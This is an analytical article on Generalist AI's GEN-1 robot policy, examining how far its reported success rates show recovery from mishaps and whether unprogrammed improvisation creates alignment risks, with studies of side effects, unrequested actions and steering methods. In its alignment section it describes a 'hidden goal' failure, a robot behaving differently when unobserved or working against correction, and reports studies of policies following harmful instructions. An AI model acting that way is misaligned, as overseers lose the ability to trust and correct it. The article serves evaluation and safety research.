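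Alternatively, some attempts in the runs may have failed. Generalist describes the runs as "without intervention", but a robot that puts a badly folded box on the pile and reaches for the next one has needed no intervention. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the rule of three for drug trials in which no patient came to harm, and advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. Similarly, someone would have to inspect all 200 boxes to know whether any were badly folded.

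The rule also applies only to the conditions of the run. A test on two hundred boxes from one batch, under the same lights, doesn't give an upper limit on how often the robot would fail in a warehouse where the cardboard is damp.

### Why success does not measure recovery

Suppose that something goes wrong in a share d of all attempts, and that the robot recovers in a share r of those. If an attempt fails only when the robot does not recover, the success rate is

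$$S = 1 - d(1 - r)$$

A 99% success rate is compatible with almost any recovery rate. If 1% of attempts go wrong, the robot never recovers. If 5% go wrong, it recovers in 80% of those cases, and if 20% go wrong, it recovers in 95%. Generalist doesn't report how often attempts go wrong or how often the robot recovers.

GEN-0 failed at box folding 19% of the time and GEN-1 fails 1% of the time, but these rates don show how much of the improvement comes from better recovery. Both models might get into trouble with 20% of the boxes, with the recovery rate rising from 5% to 95%. That would be a remarkable advance in improvisation. The success rates would be the same if GEN-1 still recovered only 5% of the time but got into trouble with only about 1% of boxes because it grips the cardboard better. The improvement probably comes from both better recovery and fewer mistakes.

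The long runs suggest that GEN-1 recovers at least sometimes, since a robot is very unlikely to handle 1,800 blocks, or sort car parts for over an hour, without a single slip. But Generalist shows several of these runs at 50 times normal speed, which makes the slips hard to count. At that speed, a three-second regrasp would last about two frames of ordinary video.

Generalist could count the slips and recoveries from the original recordings. In a day or two, a few people could watch the hour of kitting at normal speed and note every slip and what followed. They would first have to agree on what counts as a slip. If they include every grip that is a few millimetres off, d and r will both be higher than if they include only dropped parts, and the robot will seem better at recovering.

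A single genuine video of a robot turning a washer with its other hand is enough to prove that the behaviour is possible, but examples selected by the company can't show how often it works. Generalist AI wrote in August that GEN-1.5 improvises more often than GEN-1. This implies that the company has some idea of the frequency, but it gave no rate for either model.

### Questions from a newsletter and a visit by Wired

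Selection also affects the success rates, since some tasks fell short of 99%. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* asks whether nearly all, half, or a fifth of the tasks Generalist tried reached that rate. It also asks whether Generalist tried longer, more complex tasks and, if so, whether GEN-1 narrowly missed 99% on them or fell far short.

Selective reporting could inflate the 99% success rate. A robot with a true success rate of 97% will score 99 or 100 in a test of 100 attempts about one time in five. If a company tested ten such tasks and reported only those that reached 99%, it would report about two, both with scores above the true rate. The 200-box run makes this an unlikely explanation for box folding, but readers can't rule it out for every task.

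The newsletter also notes that box folding is the only task on which Generalist and a competitor did exactly the same thing. For laundry, it compares GEN-1's folding of 86 T-shirts with a Physical Intelligence model's folding of varied items in a home it had never seen, and finds the Physical Intelligence result more impressive as a response to novelty. It credits Generalist with an unmatched range of simple, dexterous tasks. But its author worries that Generalist's approach may be accurate but fail when conditions are imperfect, like a finely made rifle that jams. Generalist claims the opposite about GEN-1, and success rates under good conditions can't show who is right.

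Journalist Will Knight saw one of Generalist's robots improvise when he visited the company's offices in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in August 2026. He described the visit in Wired's *I Saw the Future of AI in a Robot That Can Learn*. The two-armed robot received a short clip of someone unzipping a purse and taking out banknotes, and then did the same with a different kind of purse. When its right gripper could not get hold of the money, it switched to the left, which had a better angle. An engineer nearby laughed and said, "It never did that before."

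Knight also saw a robot that had been given a brush and a dustpan to sweep a block into a bowl. When the brush was gone, the robot used the dustpan as a brush and flicked the block into the bowl. This departs less from the demonstrations than the scooping that Generalist had reported.

The switch of hands is good evidence because it followed an unstaged failure and was seen by a visitor with no stake in the company. But it is a single event, so it can't be used to calculate a recovery rate, and it happened in a demonstration that Generalist arranged. The robots were also apparently running GEN-1.5 rather than GEN-1, since Knight gives GEN-1.5's 59% success rate for single demonstrations. The engineer's surprise suggests that the behaviour was new, or at least rare enough that staff hadn't noticed it before.

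Wired also describes a video in which an engineer starts stacking cups and the robot, without being asked, joins in and finishes the stack. This was not a recovery, because nothing had gone wrong.

Two outside roboticists who know Generalist's work gave it measured praise. Danfei Xu of Georgia Tech told Wired that Generalist is the closest of the companies pursuing general robot models to having something customers could deploy. Karen Liu of Stanford said its strongest results suggest that its bet on data from people "may be working". Neither is quoted on how reliably the robots recover.

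### How to compare robot policies fairly

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, from the Toyota Research Institute, is a good template for a better test. The institute compared policies pretrained on many tasks with policies trained from scratch on a single task, in 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. On real robots, each policy attempted each task 50 times under each set of conditions.

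Before each trial, an evaluator arranged the objects until the camera image matched a picture of the intended layout. Every policy attempted the task from the same layout, in random order, before the evaluator moved on to the next layout. This kept a change in the lighting, for example, from favouring one policy. The evaluators did not know which policy was running. They answered yes-or-no questions about each attempt, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple and whether it had dropped it, so the results also show how far the failed attempts got.

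In Toyota's evaluation, other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials and disagreed with the original evaluators about success in 2.3% of cases. That is more than twice the failure rate Generalist reports for GEN-1. Toyota's tasks were often longer and harder to judge than GEN-1's, but scoring mistakes at that rate would make it impossible to tell a robot that succeeds 99% of the time from one that succeeds 97% of the time.

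Toyota's researchers aimed for tasks on which the policies would succeed about half the time, because differences show up most clearly there. On 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data, policies that were pretrained and then fine-tuned did significantly better than single-task policies on only 3 under normal conditions, but on 10 when the researchers changed the lighting, textures and camera positions. Tests under normal conditions alone would have missed much of the benefit of pretraining, and they could easily miss much of GEN-1's ability to recover.

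The researchers warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise, because they run too few trials to detect the effects they report. In their own study, they did not repeat the training to see how much the results vary between training runs. They tested the policies on unfamiliar objects and robot stations, but did not interrupt a task halfway through.

### Tests that put the robot in trouble

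Several research groups filled that last gap in 2026. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,000 simulated situations in which a task has already gone wrong. Most come from recorded attempts by robot policies. Annotators pick the moment when an attempt went permanently off course, and the simulator replays the recorded movements up to that point. The policy under test then takes over and must finish the original task.

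On the LIBERO tasks, a model from the robot maker Unitree succeeded 98.8% of the time from the normal start but only 48% of the time from these situations. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 had a lower normal success rate, 94.2%, but the best recovery rate of the six policies tested, 64.4%. If these recovery rates held in ordinary use, the formula above would put d at about 2% for the Unitree model and 16% for π0.5. The Unitree model would then get into trouble much less often than π0.5 but recover less often when it did, a difference that can't be seen from their normal success rates alone.

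The recovery rates depend on how Li and colleagues chose the situations. They kept only those from which a group of reference policies recovered between 10% and 90% of the time, which excluded the easiest and hardest cases. A factory robot presumably encounters many easy cases, so its recovery rate would be higher.

A single recovery rate can also hide large differences between kinds of mishap. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, one policy recovered from a badly positioned arm 86% of the time when approaching an object but only 22% of the time when placing one. Policies recovered from their own mistakes only 15% to 20% of the time, while the best alternative policy recovered from the same situations 58% to 70% of the time. Part of that gap arises because the situations came from attempts in which the original policy had failed, so a test that uses only one model's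 mistakes would put that model at a disadvantage.

*RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery in simulation and on real robots. In simulation, holding the gripper open for about a second just as it was about to grasp an object reduced π0.5's average success rate on ten tasks from 27% to 15%. In the real trials, a person disturbed the robot once per attempt, at a stage fixed in advance, by moving the object, getting in the way of the arms or forcing a slip. The evaluation was blind.

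The real trials had only ten attempts per task, too few to measure small differences reliably. When tidying a desk, π0.5 succeeded twice in ten attempts without a disturbance and three times in ten with one, but the disturbance probably didn't help. The larger effects are more convincing. After training with four times the original amount of recovery data, Liufu and colleagues' own policy averaged 75% success on two disturbed tasks, compared with 20% for π0.5.

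Other researchers are working on similar tests. *CARE* (2026) introduces a benchmark for two-armed robots and notes that most existing ones start from preset scenes and offer little support for testing recovery. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) varies both the type of disturbance and its timing, and adjusts the timing to each policy's speed. Tests of GEN-1 would need the same adjustment because it folds a box 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0. A knock after ten seconds would hit GEN-1 near the end of the job and GEN-0 less than a third of the way through.

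### A recovery test for GEN-1

The kitting task would suit such a test, because Generalist has already described what can go wrong with the washer. Staff would choose the disturbances beforehand, such as knocking the washer crooked, moving a part as the robot reaches for it, and pulling a part out of the gripper. A mechanical pusher would deliver the same knock each time, which a person can't do. GEN-1, GEN-0 and a version without pretraining would each get the same hour of robot data and face the same layouts in random order. The scorers would not know which model was running.

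Testing each model 50 times with each disturbance and 50 times with none would take 600 attempts. At two minutes per attempt, including resetting the parts, that is 20 hours of robot time. Fifty attempts would measure an 80% recovery rate to within about 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from 50% but not from 75%.

Scorers should count an attempt only if the disturbance worked, since a robot that still holds the washer firmly has nothing to recover from. They should record how long each recovery took and whether it was a retry, a switch or a new strategy. They should also separate failures where the robot stopped from those where it continued and passed an incomplete kit down the line.

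A test in which staff choose the knocks would measure how well GEN-1 recovers from those particular knocks. To predict GEN-1's success in a factory, Generalist would also need to know how often each kind of mishap happens there, which it could learn from recordings of ordinary shifts.

Damage should be counted separately, because a robot can finish the kit and still bend a part or scratch the bench. Fifty attempts at each of the three disturbances would give GEN-1 150 chances to damage something. If it damaged nothing, the rule of three would put the damage rate below 2%. On a line that handles 1,000 kits a day, with something going wrong in 5% of them, that could still mean one damaging recovery a day.

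## Whether unprogrammed behaviour raises an alignment question

A robot can complete its task and still do something its owner did not want, such as scratching the bench while finishing a kit. Generalist itself raised this problem on the day it released GEN-1.

The launch post includes a section on alignment, meaning how well a system's behaviour matches what its users want, including what they want it not to do. Generalist AI writes that improvised movements such as shaking a bag are "physical actions with real consequences". The company says that success in robotics depends on the task, the workflow and the user, and that what a robot should not do may matter more than what it must do. Emergent behaviour can therefore be a strength but "at times a liability". The post gives no example of an improvisation that went wrong.

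RoboHorizon wrote that users need to be sure a robot's creative solutions do not include "punching a hole in a wall for efficiency". The example is imaginary and closer to a joke than a forecast, and nobody has reported GEN-1 damaging a wall. Other coverage mostly treated improvisation as a pure gain. In *Generalist Hopes To Be The ChatGPT Of Robotics*, Vendrell called the bag shake "something remarkable" and then discussed the company's likely customers.

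People who train robots or work on AI safety have raised the issue without reference to GEN-1. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a model pretrained on 22 household tasks. The model backed up and retried after failed grasps, and changed its angle of approach after hitting a door frame, although no demonstration showed either behaviour. A count of finished tasks would not record the collision. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson argue that AI acting in the physical world will need new alignment techniques and new tests of safe behaviour.

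### The vase in the robot's path

RoboHorizon's wall has a precedent in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described a hypothetical robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption. Amodei and colleagues called this the problem of negative side effects. If a goal covers only one part of the surroundings, the robot has no reason to protect the rest, and training may teach it to sacrifice the rest for even a tiny gain.

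A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a small simulated test based on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. It focused on effects that are hard or impossible to reverse.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) describes a robot that knocks over a vase because it is rewarded only for moving a box. GEN-1 differs from that robot because much of its training is imitation of people, who generally walk around vases. But Generalist also uses reinforcement learning, and the paper's argument applies directly to that part of the training. If the reward is only for a filled bag, training reinforces a violent shake that fills it as much as a gentle one. Generalist has not said what its rewards measure.

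The argument, as applied to GEN-1, is that the robot makes movements nobody specified, while its users seldom state what it must not do. Training on successful handling does not reliably teach the robot those prohibitions, and some physical mistakes cannot be undone. More improvisation can therefore produce unwanted acts as well as competent ones, though people can reasonably dispute every step of this argument.

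### Movements that nobody specified

A movement that nobody programmed is not necessarily strange. If GEN-1 adapts its recoveries from recordings of people, it will mostly shake, push and regrasp things as people do. The recordings presumably contain very few people punching through walls, so RoboHorizon's example is unlikely. But GEN-1 could still make an ordinary movement at the wrong moment, such as picking up a cup that someone is still using.

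Other robot policies readily do ordinary things that nobody asked for. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language-action policies in a simulated kitchen where ten tasks were possible. When the instruction was empty, every policy started moving in all 200 trials, and five of the six completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94% of trials. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 had the highest rate, and most often put a bowl on a plate.

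The researchers also gave two versions of Nvidia's GR00T model impossible instructions, such as "paint the cabinet red", and the models completed some other task in 61% and 73% of trials. Jang and colleagues trace this to the training data. Every example pairs an instruction with a movement, and some developers even cut out the moments when the robot stands still, so the policies never learn that doing nothing can be correct.

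The researchers chose policies tuned to one family of simulated scenes, so the percentages are weak evidence about GEN-1. But an hour of packing demonstrations probably contains few examples of a robot rightly leaving things alone.

### Prohibitions that users seldom state

For a narrow job, it works well to have users state what they don't want the robot to do. A packing line handles a known range of goods, so rules such as "don't shake the glassware" would fit on a page. This works less well in a kitchen or a busy workshop, where the right rule depends on what is nearby.

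In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, George Pappas, a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* points out that the tilt, flow and path of the kettle can be identical in both cases. Banning the movement would rule out making tea, so the rule has to depend on what is under the spout.

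Even "don't touch anything else" is a poor rule. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) notes that a robot may touch the table while picking up a cup, or move one object aside to reach another. It proposes judging safety by consequences such as damage or disruption. A strict rule against contact would also forbid GEN-1's recovery of bracing a washer against a slot. Enough prohibitions to prevent every accident could also prevent most of the improvisation.

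### What careful demonstrations leave out

A more serious objection is that nobody needs to state these rules if the model can learn them by watching people. People routinely set glasses down gently and steer around obstacles. Half a million hours of recordings must include many examples, so a model that imitates people should acquire some of their care along with their skill.

Experiments partly support this. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) gave each object in a simulator a health score that starts at 100 and falls with hard knocks, extreme temperatures or spilled liquid. People demonstrated household tasks by remote control, some with the scores on screen and some without. A policy trained on all the demonstrations wiped a countertop successfully every time, but kept every object's health above 95 only 35% of the time.

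The researchers then tested two kinds of policy on a real arm, which had to shelve a cereal box near fragile objects and pour water near a laptop. Policies trained on demonstrations recorded without the health scores completed 14 of 20 attempts, but only one of them safely. Balaji and colleagues trained the other policies only on demonstrations that caused no noticeable damage, and these completed 15 of 20 attempts, 13 of them safely.

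A robot can therefore learn either care or carelessness from its demonstrations. This counts in favour of Generalist's wearable devices, because the people wearing them handle real objects. Someone who drops a real glass has to sweep it up, whereas an operator in a simulator may not notice the damage.

Recordings show how people moved but seldom why. A person who lifts a bag of jars slowly may look just like a person who is tired. To learn the difference, a model needs many examples of both fragile and sturdy contents, and a way to tell them apart. Prohibitions that everyone obeys are even harder to learn, because the forbidden actions never appear in the data.

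Imitation alone has not made other policies consistently careful. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rescored simulated runs by checking for up to eight kinds of violation, depending on the task, including a contact force above 200 newtons, a bystander object moved by more than 5 mm and a carried object tilted by more than 15 degrees. Fifteen policies that succeeded over 90% of the time at tabletop tasks committed a violation in 18% to 28% of runs. In kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful runs included a violation.

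The more successful policies were not safer, either. Across five of the kitchen policies, the success rate ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, while the share of runs without a violation stayed at about half. Fan and colleagues write that "nothing in current training or evaluation penalizes an unsafe path to the goal."

The exact percentages depend on strict limits, and few people would mind a salt shaker that moved by 6 mm. On one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every policy broke a rule, which suggests a problem with the task or the rule. Simulated contact forces are also unreliable. In a test on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe, so the problem also occurs outside simulation. That sample is too small to give a useful rate.

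Most tests would miss such violations because, as *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) observes, most widely used benchmarks emphasize the overall success rate. Researchers have recently built alternatives. *SafeStage* (2026) lists five besides its own, with checks ranging from contamination to refusal of unsafe instructions. Nobody has published results for GEN-1 on any of them.

### Harm that nobody can undo

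Most of GEN-1's published jobs have low stakes. Someone can refold a bad box or move a misplaced block, and the worst likely outcome is a spoiled phone or car part. Software can also do permanent harm without a robot, for instance by deleting the only copy of a file. The Oxford Martin School article contrasts physical harm with typos and invented facts, which overstates the difference between robot errors and software errors.

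The possible harm depends on what the robot works near, though, and people have very little time to step in. In the runs that exceeded a force limit, Fan and colleagues found that the excess typically lasted one control step in tabletop tasks and four in kitchen tasks, a fifth of a second at most. The force readings gave little warning beforehand, so a supervisor with a finger on the stop button could not have prevented the impact. Displaced objects, by contrast, tended to stay displaced, so someone could notice them and put them back.

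### Whether better improvisation brings more unwanted acts

Generalist presents improvisation mainly as protection, writing in its launch post that a model with good physical intuition can recover from the unexpected "before it gets much worse". The simulated results partly support this view, since 58% of failed runs included a violation, compared with 22% of successful ones. A robot that turns failures into successes may well cause less damage overall.

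The remaining damage would come from extra changes a robot makes while completing its task, rather than from visible failures such as dropping a jar. For example, the robot might pack the jar but also quietly rearrange the shelf.

GEN-1.5 offers some reason to expect useful and unwanted improvisation to occur together. Generalist AI suggests that the model improvises more after less fine-tuning because it stays closer to its pretraining and can draw on a broader repertoire. That repertoire would also include habits the job doesn't call for, and the same post describes at least one, sorting blocks without being asked. More fine-tuning might suppress both kinds of improvisation. But nobody has measured whether unwanted acts increase along with useful ones, so this link is only a possibility.

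### Is this just machine safety?

An engineer could accept all of this and still see no need for the word "alignment". Factories have long used fences, force limits and stop buttons to protect people from machines that move wrongly, and these work the same way whether the cause is a worn bearing, a software bug or an improvisation. Safety engineers also care about the worst case, whereas GEN-1's 99% success rate is an average. Daniele Pucci, who heads the humanoid robot company Generative Bionics, distinguishes a machine that is "clever on average" from one that is "safe in the worst case" (*Interview with Generative Bionics CEO*, Robotics & Automation News, 2026).

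The engineer is largely right about injuries to people, since a force limit protects a worker's hand regardless of why the arm moved. But a shake that would be harmless to a person can crack a jar, and a fence doesn't stop a robot from putting the jar in the wrong bin. Machine safety mostly guards against outcomes that nobody wants in any setting. Many of the prohibitions in this argument apply only to one user or one job, and a robot can violate them while staying within every force and speed limit.

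In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue that robots need layered safeguards that take account of context, partly because people can trick AI-controlled robots into unsafe actions. Pappas, a co-author, says that alignment taught chatbots to refuse harmful requests in general, whereas robots have to recognize when a reasonable request becomes dangerous. An improvising robot needs that judgement too, even when nobody is trying to trick it, and testing for it matters more than whether engineers classify it as safety or alignment.

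### Four kinds of failure

"Alignment" also covers far more serious worries than a robot cracking a jar, so it helps to distinguish the ways a robot can do something unwanted.

| Kind of failure | Example | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of skill | The robot drops a washer on the way to its slot | More precise movement would prevent it |
| Side effect | The robot fills a bag and knocks over a cup beside it | The task succeeds, but something else has changed |
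| Misread goal | The robot puts a bowl on a plate when nobody has asked for anything | The robot carries out the wrong task, or the wrong version of the right one |
| Hidden goal | The robot does as asked only while that serves another aim | Its behaviour changes when nobody is watching, or it works against correction |

The kinds can overlap, since knocking over the cup might also be clumsy. Amodei and colleagues distinguished between harm caused by a wrong objective, which would persist even with perfect learning and unlimited data, and harm caused by poor learning. Imitation blurs this distinction, because a model that has seen too few fragile objects lacks data but behaves as though its objective gave no weight to fragility.

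The GEN-1 reports contain no sign of a hidden goal, such as a robot behaving differently when unobserved or resisting being stopped. GEN-1.5's tendency to sort blocks comes closest to a goal of its own, but recordings of people tidying up would explain it without a hidden goal. Generalist does not report testing for hidden goals, so the only evidence against them is that none appeared in its demonstrations or to visiting journalists.

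### Glass, knives, blocks and paper

Suppose the robot shakes the bag to free a stuck glass jar, and the jar breaks. If the arm jerked harder than the policy commanded, the robot lacked skill. But if the arm performed exactly the shake that suits a plush toy, better control would not have prevented the damage. In that case, the robot got the jar to the bottom of the bag, but the user wanted it there in one piece, so the robot got the goal wrong. The damage isn't a side effect, because the jar is the object the robot was supposed to put in the bag.

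Staff could investigate with a weighted plastic jar and a sensor that records how hard the robot shakes it. They would then give the robot one demonstration of gentle handling. If the robot copied the movement, it already had the skill but had not connected it with jars.

A falling knife is a harder case. Cooks learn to step back instead of grabbing at one, but a robot that reaches for falling objects may not make that exception. A blade is less likely to damage a metal gripper than a hand, so the cook's rule does not transfer directly. A catch might save the knife and do no harm if nobody is nearby, but a near miss could knock the blade towards someone at the bench.

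If a robot tried to catch a falling knife and missed, the miss would be a failure of skill. But if the user would rather let the knife fall, trying to catch it would be a mistake even for a fairly skilful robot. Saving a falling object is usually the right goal, but it would be wrong here. The robot would also have only a fraction of a second to respond, so it could not ask anyone first.

The other two cases actually happened. GEN-1.5 sorted blocks by colour or category when its task was only to put one block into a bowl. Generalist lists the sorting among "intriguing emergent improvisation behaviors" but does not say how often it happened or whether the requested block reached the bowl. The sorting was a side effect if the block did reach the bowl, but if sorting replaced the task, the robot misread the goal.

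Sorting toy blocks is harmless. But if an inspector had put faulty parts on the left of a bench and good ones on the right, a robot that regrouped them by colour would destroy the record of which parts were faulty, even if it damaged none of them.

Amodei and colleagues (2016) expected side effects to be harmful on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. The sorting does not quite fit this expectation, since a model that learned it from people who like things tidy may often please its users. They also noted that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. But a change that looks helpful is easier to overlook, and staff would probably investigate scattered parts much sooner than neatly sorted ones.

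In the paper-cover case, GEN-1.5 removed a sheet of paper from a bowl, put the block in and sometimes replaced the paper. Removing the paper looks sensible if it was only an obstacle, but if someone had covered the bowl to keep dust out, the robot misjudged what its user wanted, even though no one had told it to leave the paper in place.

Replacing the paper shows how hard it is to define a side effect. The simplest measure that Amodei and colleagues discuss is a penalty on the distance

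$$d(s_i, s_0)$$

between the present state of the surroundings, s_i, and their state at the start, s_0. On this measure, the robot does better by replacing the paper than by leaving it off. But the measure also penalizes changes that other people make. If a colleague took the paper away halfway through the job, the robot could improve its score by putting it back against the colleague's wishes.

A better version compares the surroundings with what they would have been if the robot had done nothing, so it no longer penalises the robot for the colleague's change. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box, since letting go could do more harm than continuing.

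Neither measure can show whether the user wants the bowl covered. Someone who plans to add ten more blocks wants it open, while someone storing food wants it closed. A robot that replaces the paper inconsistently suits neither, because both have to check the bowl every time.

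## How a robot's improvisation can be steered and limited

Generalist AI reported in August 2026 that the more training steps developers use to fine-tune GEN-1.5 for a job, the less it improvises.

### What fine-tuning takes away

Generalist presumes that a lightly tuned model keeps more of the behaviors it learned in pretraining. Each further tuning step makes the demonstrated movements more probable and, because probabilities add up to one, everything else less probable. The model that lifted the paper off the bowl had been tuned for a single step, whereas earlier robot models could need tens of thousands to learn a task.

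Light fine-tuning makes a robot less reliable. On one task, a single fine-tuning step on one minute of data gave a success rate of 66.5%, compared with the 99% that GEN-1 reached on its best tasks with an hour of robot data. But GEN-1 still regrasped washers that had been bumped, so longer fine-tuning evidently doesn't remove every recovery.

More fine-tuning may reduce both recoveries and surprises, which is a problem for a customer who wants only the recoveries. An intermediate amount might keep the common recoveries and remove the odd habits, but Generalist has published no figures that would help identify it. The company could test this by knocking the same washer after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 fine-tuning steps, and counting recoveries and unrequested changes to the bench separately.

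Generalist AI wrote in its April launch post that it aimed to "precisely steer" its models towards what users want, but it did not name a method. Other laboratories have tried several methods.

### Adding task data

Developers can demonstrate what the robot should do when something goes wrong, as Boston Dynamics did for Atlas. They can also give careful demonstrations, which worked for the robot arm that poured water near a laptop. But demonstrations without any dangerous situations can make a policy more harmful.

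For *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 91 simulated household scenes in which following the instruction causes harm. In one, the robot is told to close a microwave while a cat sits in the way of the door. None of the tasks can be finished safely, so the right response is always to leave the task alone. The researchers fine-tuned three policies on demonstrations with the same objects and kinds of movement but no hazards. The share of attempts that ended in harm rose from 1.1% to 11% for the open-source policy OpenVLA, from 2% to 13.8% for π0, and from 19% to 34.6% for π0.5.

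The policies had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones. An hour of smooth packing data could similarly make GEN-1 better at handling bags without teaching it which ones not to shake. Developers can add demonstrations with bags of glass, but they can only cover the goods and mishaps they think of.

### Training on preferences

Preference training doesn't need perfect demonstrations. The policy makes several attempts, a judge marks which of two is better, and training makes the better one more likely. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

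$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(w)} - \log\frac{p(l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right]\right)$$

Here w is the preferred movement and l is the other one. p is the probability the policy gives a movement, and p_ref is that probability before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the policy must stick to its original behaviour. With β = 1, the formula gives 0.69 before training. If training doubles the probability of a gentle shake and halves that of a violent one, the value falls to 0.22.

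Fan and colleagues tried DPO on π0.5, using their own automatic safety checks to label the runs. On one set of simulated tabletop tasks, the share of runs with a violation fell from 15.0% to 9.2%. No people compared the runs, so the result doesn't show how well human preferences would work. People could judge things the checks leave out, such as whether a customer would want the blocks sorted. They would probably be worse than the checks at judging force, because a hard squeeze and a soft one can look the same on video.

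The method also compares only recorded movements, so if the robot shakes the bag in every recorded attempt, no comparison can favour putting it down. A toy packer may prefer the quick shake and a glassware packer the slow one, so the robot might need separate training for each.

### Steering a policy while it runs

A person can also influence a policy without retraining it. *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of doing this. Its first author, Yanwei Wang, also wrote an MIT doctoral thesis on the subject, *Steering Robots with Inference-Time Interactions* (2025), and is apparently the Felix Yanwei Wang whom Hofer quoted as a researcher at Generalist.

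The researchers mainly used diffusion policies, the type that He and colleagues tested for copying. The user clicks on a point in the camera image, sketches a path or pushes the arm by hand. For a click at position z, the software scores a planned movement τ by its average distance from that point:

$$\xi(\tau) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert s_t - z \rVert$$

where s_t is the gripper's position at step t of T. A method called stochastic sampling then favours movements for which the product

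$$p(\tau)\, e^{-\xi(\tau)}$$

is high, where p(τ) is the probability under the original policy. Because the two factors multiply, a movement has to suit both the policy and the user. A simpler method, guided diffusion, behaves more like adding the two, so it can produce a movement that heads for the right point but that the policy never learned to make.

In a toy kitchen, a real robot learned from 60 demonstrations of putting a bowl in a microwave and 60 of putting it in a sink. Users watched it begin one action and tried to switch it to another.

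| Method | Chose the intended action | Completed an action, intended or not | Completed the intended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Guided diffusion | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Stochastic sampling | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Pushing the arm by hand | 89% | 37% | 30% |

Pushing the arm usually switched the robot to the intended action, but it could leave the arm in a position that the demonstrations didn't cover, and most attempts then failed. Stochastic sampling gave the best balance, although it failed 27% of the time, compared with 10% without steering.

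Steering suits a robot that improvises because it selects among the behaviors the policy can already produce without removing any of them. But someone has to watch the robot and react in time. If the robot is shaking a jar, the jar may hit something before the person clicks.

Newer methods need less attention from a person. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026), a vision-language model plans a path once, at the start of the task. The policy then proposes five movements at a time, and a geometric check compares them with the path in less than a millisecond. This filters out erratic movements. But a path planned before the toy snags won't include lifting the bag, so the check might reject a good recovery too.

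*RoboPrompt* (2026) converts occasional human input into a rough draft of a movement, which the policy refines, and developers can adjust how much the draft influences the result. *SteerAct* (2026) changes a single feature inside the network, basing the timing and strength of each change on that feature's recent activity. If researchers could find a feature linked to sorting blocks, they might be able to suppress that habit without affecting the recoveries.

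These methods cannot supply an ability that the policy lacks. *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that steering assumes the policy can already produce a suitable action but has trouble choosing it. According to *Guided Streaming Stochastic Interpolant Policy*, most existing methods also work on whole chunks of movement and react too slowly for jobs such as avoiding obstacles.

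### Stopping in unfamiliar situations

A robot could stop or call someone when it meets a situation that its training didn't cover. One way to do this is to measure how much the current images differ from those in the training data, and stop the robot when the difference passes a threshold. The threshold is hard to set. Even if it lets 99% of normal attempts through, a robot folding a box every 12 seconds will stop unnecessarily about three times an hour.

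A bigger problem is that the robot improvises in situations the task's data don't cover. A detector based only on the packing recordings might stop the robot as soon as the toy snagged, before it could shake the bag. A detector based on all the pretraining data would probably classify the snag as ordinary and let the robot shake the bag. But it would also classify a bag with a glass jar in it as ordinary, because people handle jars all the time, so it might let the robot shake that bag too.

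Some methods try to keep the robot out of unfamiliar situations. *PPGuide* (2026) describes one, Latent Policy Barrier, which predicts when the robot is heading for unfamiliar observations and steers the policy away from them. This should help with recoveries that return the robot to a normal state, such as setting a washer down and picking it up again. But it might discourage recoveries that pass through an unfamiliar state first, such as turning the washer in mid-air.

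Familiar movements can also be dangerous at the wrong moment. *OGAM* (2026) tested OpenVLA on 87 generated instructions, and the policy completed none of the 24 that were feasible. In 43 of the 87 runs, it carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training instead. Thirteen runs produced hazards that the instructions hadn't called for, including three tipped wine bottles and a stove left on.

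In 42 runs, the robot's behaviour involved objects that the instruction had not named. The study proposes monitoring which objects the policy attends to while it runs, which could expose such a mismatch. Such monitoring might catch GEN-1.5 sorting blocks that nobody mentioned, but it might also stop the robot from clearing paper off a bowl.

Asking for help works best when the system can describe its options in words. In *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023), Ren, Dixit and colleagues had a language model propose next steps. If more than one remained plausible after a statistical check, the robot asked a person to choose. GEN-1 doesn't list its options, so developers would need another measure of uncertainty, such as how much several sampled movements differ. That could work for a snagged bag, because the robot can wait for an answer.

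### Limits on force, speed and workspace

Engineers can also put a separate controller between the policy and the motors to cap the arm's speed, stop it when sensors measure too much force, and keep the gripper inside a fixed space. They can test this short program much more thoroughly than a network with billions of parameters.

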